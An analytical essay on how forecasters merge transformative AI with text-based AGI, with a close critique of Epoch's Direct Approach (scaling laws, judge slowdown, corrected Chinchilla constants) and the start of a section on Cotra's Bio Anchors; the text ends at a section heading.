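# Is text-based AGI the right target for forecasting transformative AI?

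## What transformative AI and AGI mean, and why forecasters merge them

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. TAI is defined by its effect on the world and AGI by its abilities, so in principle either could arrive without the other. But forecasters tend to give one date for both, and many tie that date to the skill of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

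A list in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) illustrates the habit of merging the two terms. The paper examines how much a society should pay to avoid the worst outcomes of advanced AI, and it lists five years that various sources have given for the arrival of transformative AI: 2027, 2032, 2033, 2040 and 2047. The sources answered different questions, so the twenty-year range doesn't show how far apart experts are on any one of them.

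- 2027 has two sources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, found it plausible that models could by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, according to Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. The other source is AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and Lifland among others. The forecast behind it, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, dates a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.
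- 2032 is the median answer, as of April 2026, to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site. The event is a single software system that passes several tests. One of them, as Manifold's mirror of the question spells out, is a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to catch the machine out.
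- 2033 comes from the "direct approach" of the research group Epoch AI, which dates a language model whose text a judge cannot tell from human writing.
- 2040 comes from Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model, and the event is roughly a program that can do most remote jobs.
- 2047 comes from a survey of AI researchers about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each of these events is something a machine can do rather than a change in society. The events also differ considerably from each other. A machine that codes superbly might fail the conversation with the judges, and would certainly fail at "every task".

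The list mixes a most likely year, the 2027 entry, with medians, as well as mixing a coding milestone with a conversational one. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that their scenario shows something like their mode, and that their median date for AGI was somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode can fall years before the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The discussion under *Comments on AI 2027* gives 2028, 2030 and 2033 as different forecasters' medians for the superhuman coder.

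This barely affects Growiec and Prettner's argument about the value of safety research, which hardly depends on the dates, but it matters to anyone who wants to plan around them.

### An effect and an ability

The term "transformative AI" originated in grant-making. Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how large the impact of a cause could be. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore defined the term by comparison with the biggest changes in history, as AI that precipitates "a transition comparable to" the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one.

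He thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that a system can meet in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing another technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of human labour. The third way is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of the transition.

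The jobs route describes what a machine can do and at what price, with no mention of a transition. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he expected that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the simple one. He then used the detailed one for the predictions in the rest of the post, including his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. So the post that introduced the term had already shifted from effect to ability, understandably, because he wanted people to be able to judge whether transformative AI had arrived.

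In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but doesn't specify how radical. Another places transformative AI somewhere between a system for one narrow task and a superintelligence, a range that includes nearly everything. The other two, including Karnofsky's, compare it with the industrial revolution, which is more specific but leaves unclear what would count as comparable.

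Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remedy was to separate three levels of change. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but had few other uses. Electricity spread through every sector and altered daily life. In their account, only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the nature of civilisation, and their chart of world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years bends sharply only at the industrial revolution. All these changes are practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo them with the knowledge and resources it has. The forecast date for transformative AI depends greatly on which level is chosen. AI-driven surveillance might soon qualify at the level of nuclear weapons, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered it already possible for a government with enough money and thought the outcome depended more on politics than on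 technology.

The ambiguity has persisted since their paper. Open Philanthropy published a note solely to stress that it meant an extremely large change. In *Beyond the AI Hype*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations complains about the lack of clarity and then settles on the broad "radical changes" wording.

AGI describes what a system can do, and there is no agreed test for it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common meaning in *AGI* as a system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. It traces an early use to 1997, when Mark Gubrud wrote about AI that could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. RAND (2025), working with the Centre for Future Generations, sets a lower bar of "most economically useful cognitive work". AI companies have their own definitions.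 METR's working definition excludes physical work and requires expert quality on projects that last months.

Text-based AGI is a language model that matches people on tasks that can be both assigned and completed in writing, such as drafting a contract. It need not see, move or run a laboratory. AGI covers all of these tasks as well as others, such as editing a film or repairing a boiler.

### How they came to share a date

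In 2016, Karnofsky looked for trends to extrapolate and found little he could use. The best candidate was the date when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain, but the review he relied on gave many reasons why this had very limited relevance to what AI would be able to do.

Starting in 2020, researchers published scaling laws for language models, which showed that a model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as developers train it with more computation and data. Forecasters could now extend a curve instead of polling colleagues, and text models had the best data on how performance grows with scale.

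One reason forecasters merge the two is that so much professional work is done in text. METR expects AGI to automate cognitive work in fields including software, law, finance, medical diagnosis and drug discovery, where much of what people produce is documents or code. There is also a reasonable argument that a sufficiently good text model could work on AI research and robotics, and so might help build machines that do physical jobs. If that is right, AI's inability to do those jobs is temporary.

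An ability is also easier to extrapolate than a social effect. How well a model writes code depends on the model and the tools around it. Whether economic growth doubles also depends on which firms buy the model, what regulators permit and how fast anyone can build power stations, and nobody has a smooth trend to extrapolate for those factors.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three stages. Capability exists once some system has the ability, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows incorporate the ability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation.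 A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

All five dates listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* belong to the capability stage. Even the start of RAND's last stage, a measurable rise in productivity, falls far short of the industrial revolution that the simple definition of transformative AI requires.

It is an open question how long the gaps between stages last. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They contrast this with the speed of software, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Convergence Analysis, a research group that stresses the difference between developing transformative AI and transforming society with it, uses the same ChatGPT figure to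 suggest that the lag could shrink to months or a couple of years. The figure seems to be weak evidence for so short a lag. It shows only how quickly people started using a chatbot, which takes a minute, whereas factories had to change how they worked before electricity made them more productive.

The RAND report needs some care, because language models did the primary drafting and the human team then checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues disclose this and list "conflated distinct concepts" among the faults they had to correct. A few such conflations seem to remain. In the summary, the survey date of 2047 is for machines that outperform people at every task, but in the methods chapter it is for machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person. The easier standard comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Karnofsky cited in 2016. The report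 also lists transformative AI under definitions of AGI. It names Cotra's model as an example of work on transformative AI, then a chapter later presents her result as a median date for "AGI arrival".

Its two figures for the Metaculus question also disagree. A footnote puts the forecast at five years from 2025, and a later chapter puts it at about 2033. Copies of the question show that both were roughly right when taken. The median on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025 and July 2032 that August, and it was September 2032 in the copy that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026. The crowd's date therefore moved more than two years later during 2025. The report's headline finding, that forecasts have moved earlier across all methods, still holds over the longer run (the same chapter has the crowd at about 2070 in 2020), but it doesn't reflect the reversal in 2025.

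### Three claims inside one date

Anyone who uses the arrival of text-based AGI as the date of transformative AI is making three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two are true.

The sufficiency claim is that text-based AGI would bring about transformative AI. Suppose a model could do all of a drug company's written work in an afternoon, from the chemistry to the regulatory filings. The clinical trials would still take six years and the factory another three, so patients would get new medicines only somewhat sooner. If most industries have a similarly slow step, every office could use text-based AGI without causing a second industrial revolution, because the boost to the economy would be substantial but temporary.

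The necessity claim is that nothing short of text-based AGI would be transformative. Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" to avoid assuming this. His examples include AI that speeds up one very important area of science while remaining limited elsewhere, and AI that makes mass surveillance cheap by removing the labour of going through the data. A system trained only on materials data would also be transformative if it found a way to make electricity at a twentieth of today's price, even though it couldn't write a passable letter.

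The remaining claim is that the two events come so close together that one date serves for both. Suppose that text-based AGI arrives in 2030, that it sets off a new industrial revolution, and that nothing weaker could have done so. Firms then spend thirty years rebuilding themselves around it, as factories did with electricity. AGI is both sufficient and necessary for the transformation, but the single date is still wrong by about thirty years. The word "precipitates" in the definition of transformative AI adds another problem. If the 2030 model would need thirty years to transform society and a better 2040 model would need only five, the later model overtakes the earlier one, and the definition doesn't settle which of them was the transformative AI.

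People rarely need all three claims to make their point. Someone who says there is no hurry because language models are still far from human level is relying on necessity. The prediction that human-level text means upheaval within a few years relies on sufficiency and timing, and could be right even if a narrower system causes upheaval first.

Researchers disagree about whether transformative AI or AGI is the higher bar. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive term than AGI, and expected that AGI would probably, but not definitely, qualify as transformative. Growiec and Prettner quote his definition but set the bar for transformative AI somewhat higher than the bar for AGI, because they also require wide economic use. The date AGI arrives is therefore roughly the latest date for transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition, but the earliest under Growiec and Prettner's.

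### What a good target needs

The outcome forecasters care about may not be the best one to forecast, because a useful target has to meet four conditions. People have to be able to observe whether it has happened, and it has to come early enough that they can still act. Some trend has to lead towards it, or the forecast is just a guess. It also has to be tied to something people care about, or they have no reason to want the date.

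People care about whether AI will cause an industrial revolution, but this is a difficult target for forecasting. Such a revolution shows up in the statistics only once it is well under way, and it depends on many decisions that no one can extrapolate. Forecasting AI's abilities instead gives an earlier event and a better trend to extrapolate, but abilities are less closely tied to the consequences.

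Making a target easy to observe also narrows it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site can't just ask about "AGI" but must set concrete conditions, so that someone can decide the question. Narrower targets are easier to hit, so the site's dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. This difference in definitions may explain part of the gap between 2032 and 2047.

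The superhuman coder fails as a forecasting target for a different reason. The forecast is about what a leading company develops internally, so outsiders might learn that it had happened only months afterwards, if at all. The milestone does come early, and it matters because such a system would probably speed up AI research itself. It can also be forecast partly from an existing trend. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* reaches its date partly by extending the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems complete.

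Cotra, whose bio anchors model supplied the 2040 in the list, wrote in early 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she tries to avoid the term AGI because she finds it vague and easy to water down. She proposes forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead, meaning AI systems, together with the chips, power plants and robots that sustain them, that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. This depends on deployment as well as ability, since a model that could run a power grid does not count until it has the robots to do it. She regards this as an advantage because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own hardware would stop running when that hardware failed.

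Few milestones are tied more closely to what she cares about, and this one is vivid enough that people who disagree about it will know what they disagree about. But it would come late, and Planned Obsolescence warns against waiting for it before putting safeguards in place. It also concedes that there would probably be a period when nobody could tell how replaceable the last human workers were. Her estimate that the milestone is more likely than not within ten years isn't extrapolated from a trend. Text prediction, by contrast, has an excellent trend to extrapolate, but forecasters have to argue for its link to human affairs.

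## Epoch's Direct Approach: text that cannot be told from human writing

The Direct Approach is a method for estimating how much computation it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. Epoch AI published it in 2023, and it is the source of the 2033 date in Growiec and Prettner's list. It ties transformation to text more closely than the sources of the other four dates do. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) assumes that transformative AI will be a model trained to continue text, and that it will arrive once such a model can stay coherent over a long enough passage.

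The method is "direct" because it extrapolates from measurements of language models, whereas Cotra's bio anchors model starts from the human brain. Researchers measure a model's error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is the error that scaling laws describe. But nobody knows what a given error means for a model's abilities, such as whether a model can do chemistry once its error drops from 1.94 to 1.84. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed converting the error into the amount of text someone would have to read to recognize that a model wrote it.

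### The scaling law

The curve Epoch extrapolates comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 language models to learn how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended in 2020 that most of any increase in computation go into size, so that with ten times the computation, a model would be 5.5 times larger but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla took the same computation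 to train as Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size, and did better on a wide range of tests.

One of their three ways of finding the right balance was to fit a formula to the error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. These terms shrink as N and D grow, but E is constant. The DeepMind team interpreted E as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have because people could always have written something else. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

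Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP). For any given amount of compute, one combination of N and D therefore minimizes the loss, and the formula gives that minimum.

### From loss to a reader's verdict

Cross-entropy loss is the sum of two quantities. One is the entropy of the text, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If E really is the entropy, everything above E is KL divergence. By the published formula, Chinchilla's excess over E is about 0.08 for limited size plus 0.16 for limited text, or roughly 0.25 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms.)

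KL divergence measures how easily an ideal judge could tell human writing from a model's. The judge knows exactly how likely a person would be to write each next token, and how likely the model would be. Each token the judge reads multiplies the odds that a human wrote the text by the ratio of the first probability to the second. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio when the text is human. At 0.25 nats, a typical token of human writing multiplies the odds by about 1.28.

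To turn this into a reading length, Barnett and Besiroglu use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The judge starts at fifty-fifty and reads until 90% sure either way, which means odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction when the judge stops is 0.9 × 2.2 minus 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. The expected number of tokens is 1.76 divided by the KL divergence per token. For Chinchilla this is about 7 tokens, so an ideal judge would usually reach a verdict within a sentence.

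A model's *k-performance* is the number of tokens a judge needs to tell its text from human writing. The report's example is a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Nearly all games end sooner, so the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster.

Human judges are far from ideal, so the method includes a "slowdown" factor. A judge with a slowdown of 50 gets a fiftieth as much evidence from each token as an ideal judge would, which on average is the same as noticing one clue in fifty. Such a judge would need about 360 tokens, or a few paragraphs, to tell Chinchilla's text from human writing.

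The remaining choice is how long a model's text must stay indistinguishable from human writing. Epoch based this length on scientific papers because it thought automating science was the most likely way for software alone to be transformative. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, a web page that uses the method to forecast a date, puts the average paper at 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens. Epoch then used an internal poll to set the required length at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (an 80% interval). The geometric midpoint of that range is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers.

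### What it takes to last 10,000 tokens

Suppose the model's text must pass as human for 10,000 tokens against a judge with a slowdown of 50. An ideal judge would then need 200 tokens, so the KL divergence has to fall to 1.76/200, or about 0.009 nats per token, which is about 1/28 of Chinchilla's.

The cheapest way to get there leaves about 0.0040 nats of error from limited size and 0.0048 from limited text. Solving the two terms of the formula separately gives:

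- N = (406.4/0.0040)^(1/0.34), or about 5 × 10^14 parameters
- D = (410.7/0.0048)^(1/0.28), or about 4 × 10^17 tokens

Training the model would take about 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. That is about two billion times the roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

The estimate is extremely sensitive to its two inputs, the length of the passage and the sharpness of the judge. The relation between computation and k-performance is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, although they describe it as linear. With these constants, the excess loss is inversely proportional to computation raised to the power 0.154, so a passage ten times longer or a judge ten times sharper requires about three million times the computation. The requirement would be about 4 × 10^26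 FLOP at 1,000 tokens and about 4 × 10^39 FLOP at 100,000 tokens.

Neither number came from an experiment. For the slowdown, Epoch's staff gave a range of roughly 10 to 290 (15th to 85th percentile). That range alone changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. If their guesses about slowdown and length are independent, the middle 80% of the resulting estimates spans about eighteen orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise the bio anchors model for a range of over twenty orders of magnitude. The two ranges may not be strictly comparable, but the Direct Approach is also imprecise.

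Epoch did propose an experiment to narrow the estimate of the slowdown, which is how much more text a person needs than an ideal judge. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for being right about nine times in ten. Comparing their stopping points with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown and show whether it is the same for different kinds of text, as the method requires. On its page for the interactive model, Epoch still calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective of the model's parameters, for lack of reliable data.

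### Correcting the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues went back to the scaling law. They reconstructed the original results from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's size and computation from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got noticeably different constants.

They found two faults in the original. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the penalty for limited text by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed the second fault. There were already signs of error in the DeepMind paper. It reported one of its exponents as lying between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have taken about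 600,000 training runs. Its formula also implied that Chinchilla should have had about 70 tokens of text for each parameter, but DeepMind had trained it on 20, which is about what the corrected formula implies.

The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to results on C4, a public collection of web text. The table repeats the calculation for 10,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50 with each set of constants.

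| Constants | Chinchilla's excess loss (nats) | Parameters needed | Tokens needed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.25 | 5 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^33 |
| The same, unrounded | 0.23 | 6 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^17 | 7 × 10^32 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.16 | 3 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^30 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.16 | 2 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^30 |

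The correction cuts the requirement by about two orders of magnitude, almost entirely by reducing the amount of text needed. The model would still need about 2,500 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on.

In Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, rerunning one of Epoch's own programs with the new constants produced a similar shift. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and the median date from 2054 to 2044. The program's settings differ from the interactive model's, so these dates are useful mainly for showing the size of the change.

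A more serious problem is the uncertainty in E. The model has to come within 0.009 nats of the entropy of text, so the method needs a very precise estimate of that entropy. But the new fit's value of E differs from DeepMind's by 0.12 nats and has a standard error of 0.03. If the true entropy were just 0.01 nats below the fitted E, a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text would still have 0.01 nats of divergence. The judge would catch it after about 8,800 tokens, and no amount of computation would raise that to 10,000.

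Readers raised a version of this objection in 2023, pointing out that E is only the loss that one kind of model, trained in one way, approaches on one body of text. Barnett agreed that E need not equal the entropy, and added that a model that sees only a limited stretch of text probably wouldn't reach the entropy. He saw no fundamental problem as long as the class of possible models was broad enough. That seems right in principle, but the numbers leave almost no room for error in E.

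The Direct Approach also depends on how far the curve can be extended, because it needs the size of the two penalties at millions or billions of times Chinchilla's computation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula predicts loss less accurately as the gap in computation grows between the models used to fit it and the models it is applied to. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed a slight bend in the line they were extrapolating. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds DeepMind's advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and training text robust, but that advice depends only on the balance between the two penalties.

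### From computation to a date

When Barnett presented the method in 2023, his central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he gave 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound. He based these figures partly on a rough judgment of how long a text Chinchilla could reason coherently over. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should put the slowdown somewhere between 10 and 50, and can then use the chart to find the compute required for a full paper. But coherence is a different test from being indistinguishable from human writing, because a passage can make perfect sense and still be recognizable as machine-written.

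The interactive model compares the requirement with the computation a developer could afford in each future year. It starts with a budget of $61 million for the largest training run of 2023, which buys roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That is nearly eight factors of ten short of 10^33. Bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms narrow the gap each year. If together they supplied one factor of ten a year, the gap would close around 2031, and the corrected constants would bring that forward by a little over two years. But spending can't outgrow the world economy for ever, so the model caps a single training run at between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. It also limits how far algorithms can improve. Once these limits bind, each further factor of ten takes much longer, so the forecast has a tail that runs to the end of the century.

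Epoch made two adjustments to the requirement before computing dates. The original estimates gave some probability to amounts of computation that developers had already used, which would mean that transformative AI already existed, so Epoch moved probability away from requirements near or below 10^25. It also treated the result as an upper bound and moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a log scale, so a requirement of 10^33 becomes about 5 × 10^30. This second adjustment affects the result about as much as correcting the constants does, and it rests on judgement.

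The Direct Approach's median date has moved several times. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded a median of 2036 for the version released in May 2023. Henshall (2024), in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, reported a median of 2033 as of January 2024, with a 10% chance by 2025. Epoch AI's page now shows a median of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030. The page's changelog includes faster growth in spending and faster algorithmic progress, but nothing after January 2024 that would explain the move from 2033 to 2029.

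The spending figures on that page are odd. The text assumes growth of 146% to 246% a year, but the historical range it cites is 26% to 151%, and the technical appendix still has the older assumption of about 34% to 91%. The new figures may be multipliers written as growth rates, in which case the intended range is 46% to 146%. The page also still lists the uncorrected scaling law. These problems are a reason to give little weight to a difference of four years, though they don't make the method wrong.

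The choice of judge matters more. Convergence Analysis started from the version with a median of 2033. When it narrowed the range for the slowdown, which is how many times slower human judges are than an ideal one, from 6.6–433 to 5–100, the median moved to 2039. With judges only two to five times slower than ideal, it moved to 2076. Requiring ten times as much text gave 2057. In this model, a second industrial revolution comes more than forty years later if human readers are very good at spotting machine prose, which can't be right as a statement about the economy.

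Hadshar tried replacing other inputs with answers from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and some of the questions matched the model's assumptions about spending and algorithms. Using the superforecasters' answers moved the median date from 2036 to 2065, and using the other experts' answers moved it to 2052. Growth in spending made the biggest difference, followed closely by the pace of progress in algorithms. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch assumed 34% to 91%.

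Whatever the inputs, the output is the first year in which someone could afford the necessary training. Epoch's page describes this as the date transformative AI "will be deployed", but nothing in the calculation represents deployment. The page defines transformative AI as AI that would precipitate an industrial revolution "if deployed widely", so a system could qualify because of what it is able to do, even if it had not yet had that effect.

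### Indistinguishability and competence

The method rests on a principle that Barnett and Besiroglu state as "indistinguishability implies competence". A judge could use any defect in a model's ability as a scientist to tell it from a human, so a model that no judge can tell from a human has no such defect. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 relies on the same intuition. Barnett and Besiroglu stress that the converse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go in a style no person would use. Perfect imitation is one route to human-level ability and possibly a very wasteful one, so they present their result as an upper bound on the computation required.

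One objection is that a model could imitate a scientist without being able to do science. Henshall gives the example of Russell Crowe, who played the mathematician John Nash convincingly but couldn't do Nash's mathematics. Epoch replied that language models learn to reason as they grow, and don't merely imitate the surface of reasoning. That reply assumes much of what is in dispute, but the analogy is also weaker than it looks, because Crowe had a script. If he had needed to write new proofs for an hour in front of a number theorist, the number theorist would have noticed that he couldn't do the mathematics.

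That answer relies on the number theorist, which makes the slowdown a problem. The principle is convincing when the judge is very good, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge tools and unlimited time. But a slowdown of 50 describes a judge who misses nearly everything. Passing such a judge for 10,000 tokens is much easier than passing an ideal one, and it doesn't make the model more competent, because a wrong proof is still wrong if the judge misses the error.

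In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere calls the approach elegant but finds the slowdown irritating. He points out that judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and that real people probably also take some evidence to point in the opposite direction. He adds that a model's output might be nearly perfect except for an occasional clear giveaway, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures.

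This can make the formula's estimate far too high. Suppose a model imitates human writing perfectly except that one token in 200, on average, is something no person would ever write there. Its KL divergence is only 0.005 nats, because the training loss is averaged over human text and barely reflects the blunders. The formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 50 would need about 17,500 tokens to identify the model, but anyone who recognises a blunder would catch it within a paragraph or two.

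Critics also objected that an important new paper isn't a sample from the distribution of old papers, since its value lies in going beyond them. A model could match the distribution closely and only rehash what is known. Barnett thought this was a good point, but replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches, and that models such as GPT-3.5 already produced original work such as poems despite having learned by imitation. However, a new theory has to be true as well as original, which a poem does not.

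A related objection is that a finished paper hides the experiments behind it. Barnett originally argued that whatever produces high-quality, non-fraudulent papers must also have carried out the research. This argument depends on the papers not being fraudulent, but a model could write up a drug trial that never took place, with plausible numbers and a sensible discussion of side effects, and no amount of reading would reveal the fraud. When a reader pointed out that science requires looking at the world, Barnett agreed. He said he was mainly trying to predict human-level reasoning over long sequences, which might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away.

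The models behind the scaling law also learned from web text, little of which is science. Their average loss could keep falling because they got better at predicting product reviews, without improving at chemistry. Barnett's only good answer was that nothing better was available, and he hoped someone would measure scaling on scientific text. The difference between the first and last rows of the table doesn't show how much using scientific text would change the results, because both collections are web text and most of the difference probably comes from DeepMind's fitting error.

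A more technical objection is that the step from single tokens to long passages assumes language is *stationary* (its statistics don't change over time) and *ergodic* (a long enough sample reveals all of them). Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither, because a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation. Sempere also thought it reasonable, though he wondered whether it fails for novel discoveries. A commenter argued that it biases the forecast towards early dates. Much of what people write responds to events that aren't in the text, and a model that sees only the text learns to make up the missing causes. This version of the objection seems the most worrying, since a model that invents its evidence would be of little use for science.

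The last gap in the argument is the step from a model that reasons well to transformative AI. Barnett said in discussion that his presentation had implicitly assumed the second would follow from the first. He found this assumption questionable, and hadn't defended it because he considered it separate from the report's purpose. The assumption is the sufficiency claim, so the Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI from text without arguing that text would be enough.

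In Hadshar's comparison, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' inputs. When the tournament asked them directly for that probability, their median answer was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. For the experts, the model gives 65%, and their direct forecast was 16%. Some of this gap must reflect doubt about the scaling law or the judge, but some may reflect doubt that good machine scientists would make the economy grow by 15% a year.

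### What pretraining loss leaves out

All of these calculations concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning afterwards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This can make the model much better at mathematics or programming but its writing less like a person's, so its loss on human text may get worse. Developers also let models work longer on each problem, for example by drafting a proof, finding a gap and trying again. This can improve the answer, but it doesn't change the model's pretraining loss.

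Even in pretraining, developers no longer usually aim for the lowest loss their training budget allows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss within a fixed training budget. Developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter because these models are cheaper to run. Running models is a growing part of the effort. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity.

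Barnett and Besiroglu can reasonably reply that they claimed only an upper bound, which still holds if reinforcement learning reaches competence with less compute. Epoch AI allowed for this in 2023, saying that someone might find a more efficient way to automate high-quality reasoning than training large models to imitate it. It expected the bound to be at most a few orders of magnitude too high, provided that models of this general type remained dominant. However, an upper bound doesn't show how soon to prepare, and the newer methods undermine the test as well as the estimate. A model could be better at mathematics than the judge and still fail the k-performance test, because the judge might recognise a chatbot's manner within a paragraph.

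Barnett and Besiroglu never put much weight on the model's dates. Barnett wrote in 2023 that the most likely outcome was that the framework would prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he still thought it better than what existed. Besiroglu told Henshall in January 2024 that researchers at Epoch tended to expect slower progress than the model suggested. He also thought the model's date was later than some AI leaders' dates for AGI largely because transformative AI is harder to achieve than AGI. Epoch switched off the model's interactive controls in March 2024.

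Epoch AI's later essay, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, instead argues that it is more useful to describe timelines by AI's effects on the world. It treats the automation of labour as the main reason companies develop AI. It considers a shift to an economy in which AI does most of the important tasks and growth is at least ten times faster than today.

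## Bio Anchors: a program that can do most remote jobs

Bio Anchors is a model that Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. It is the source of the 2040 date in Growiec and Prettner's list. Cotra started from the transformation and worked back to a program that could cause it, whereas the Direct Approach starts from text and assumes that transformation will follow.

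Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered what a single model would have to do to raise economic growth from 3% a year to roughly 30%. At that rate, the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. She thought a model could achieve this by taking over a wide range of jobs, so that large parts of the economy ran at the speed of software. Or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering to produce another powerful technology within a couple of years, such as manufacturing that places individual atoms.

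In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summed up this target as a model that can do almost all the tasks of remote workers, especially those in scientific research. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* defines remote work as anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection.

### What the target adds to writing, and what it omits

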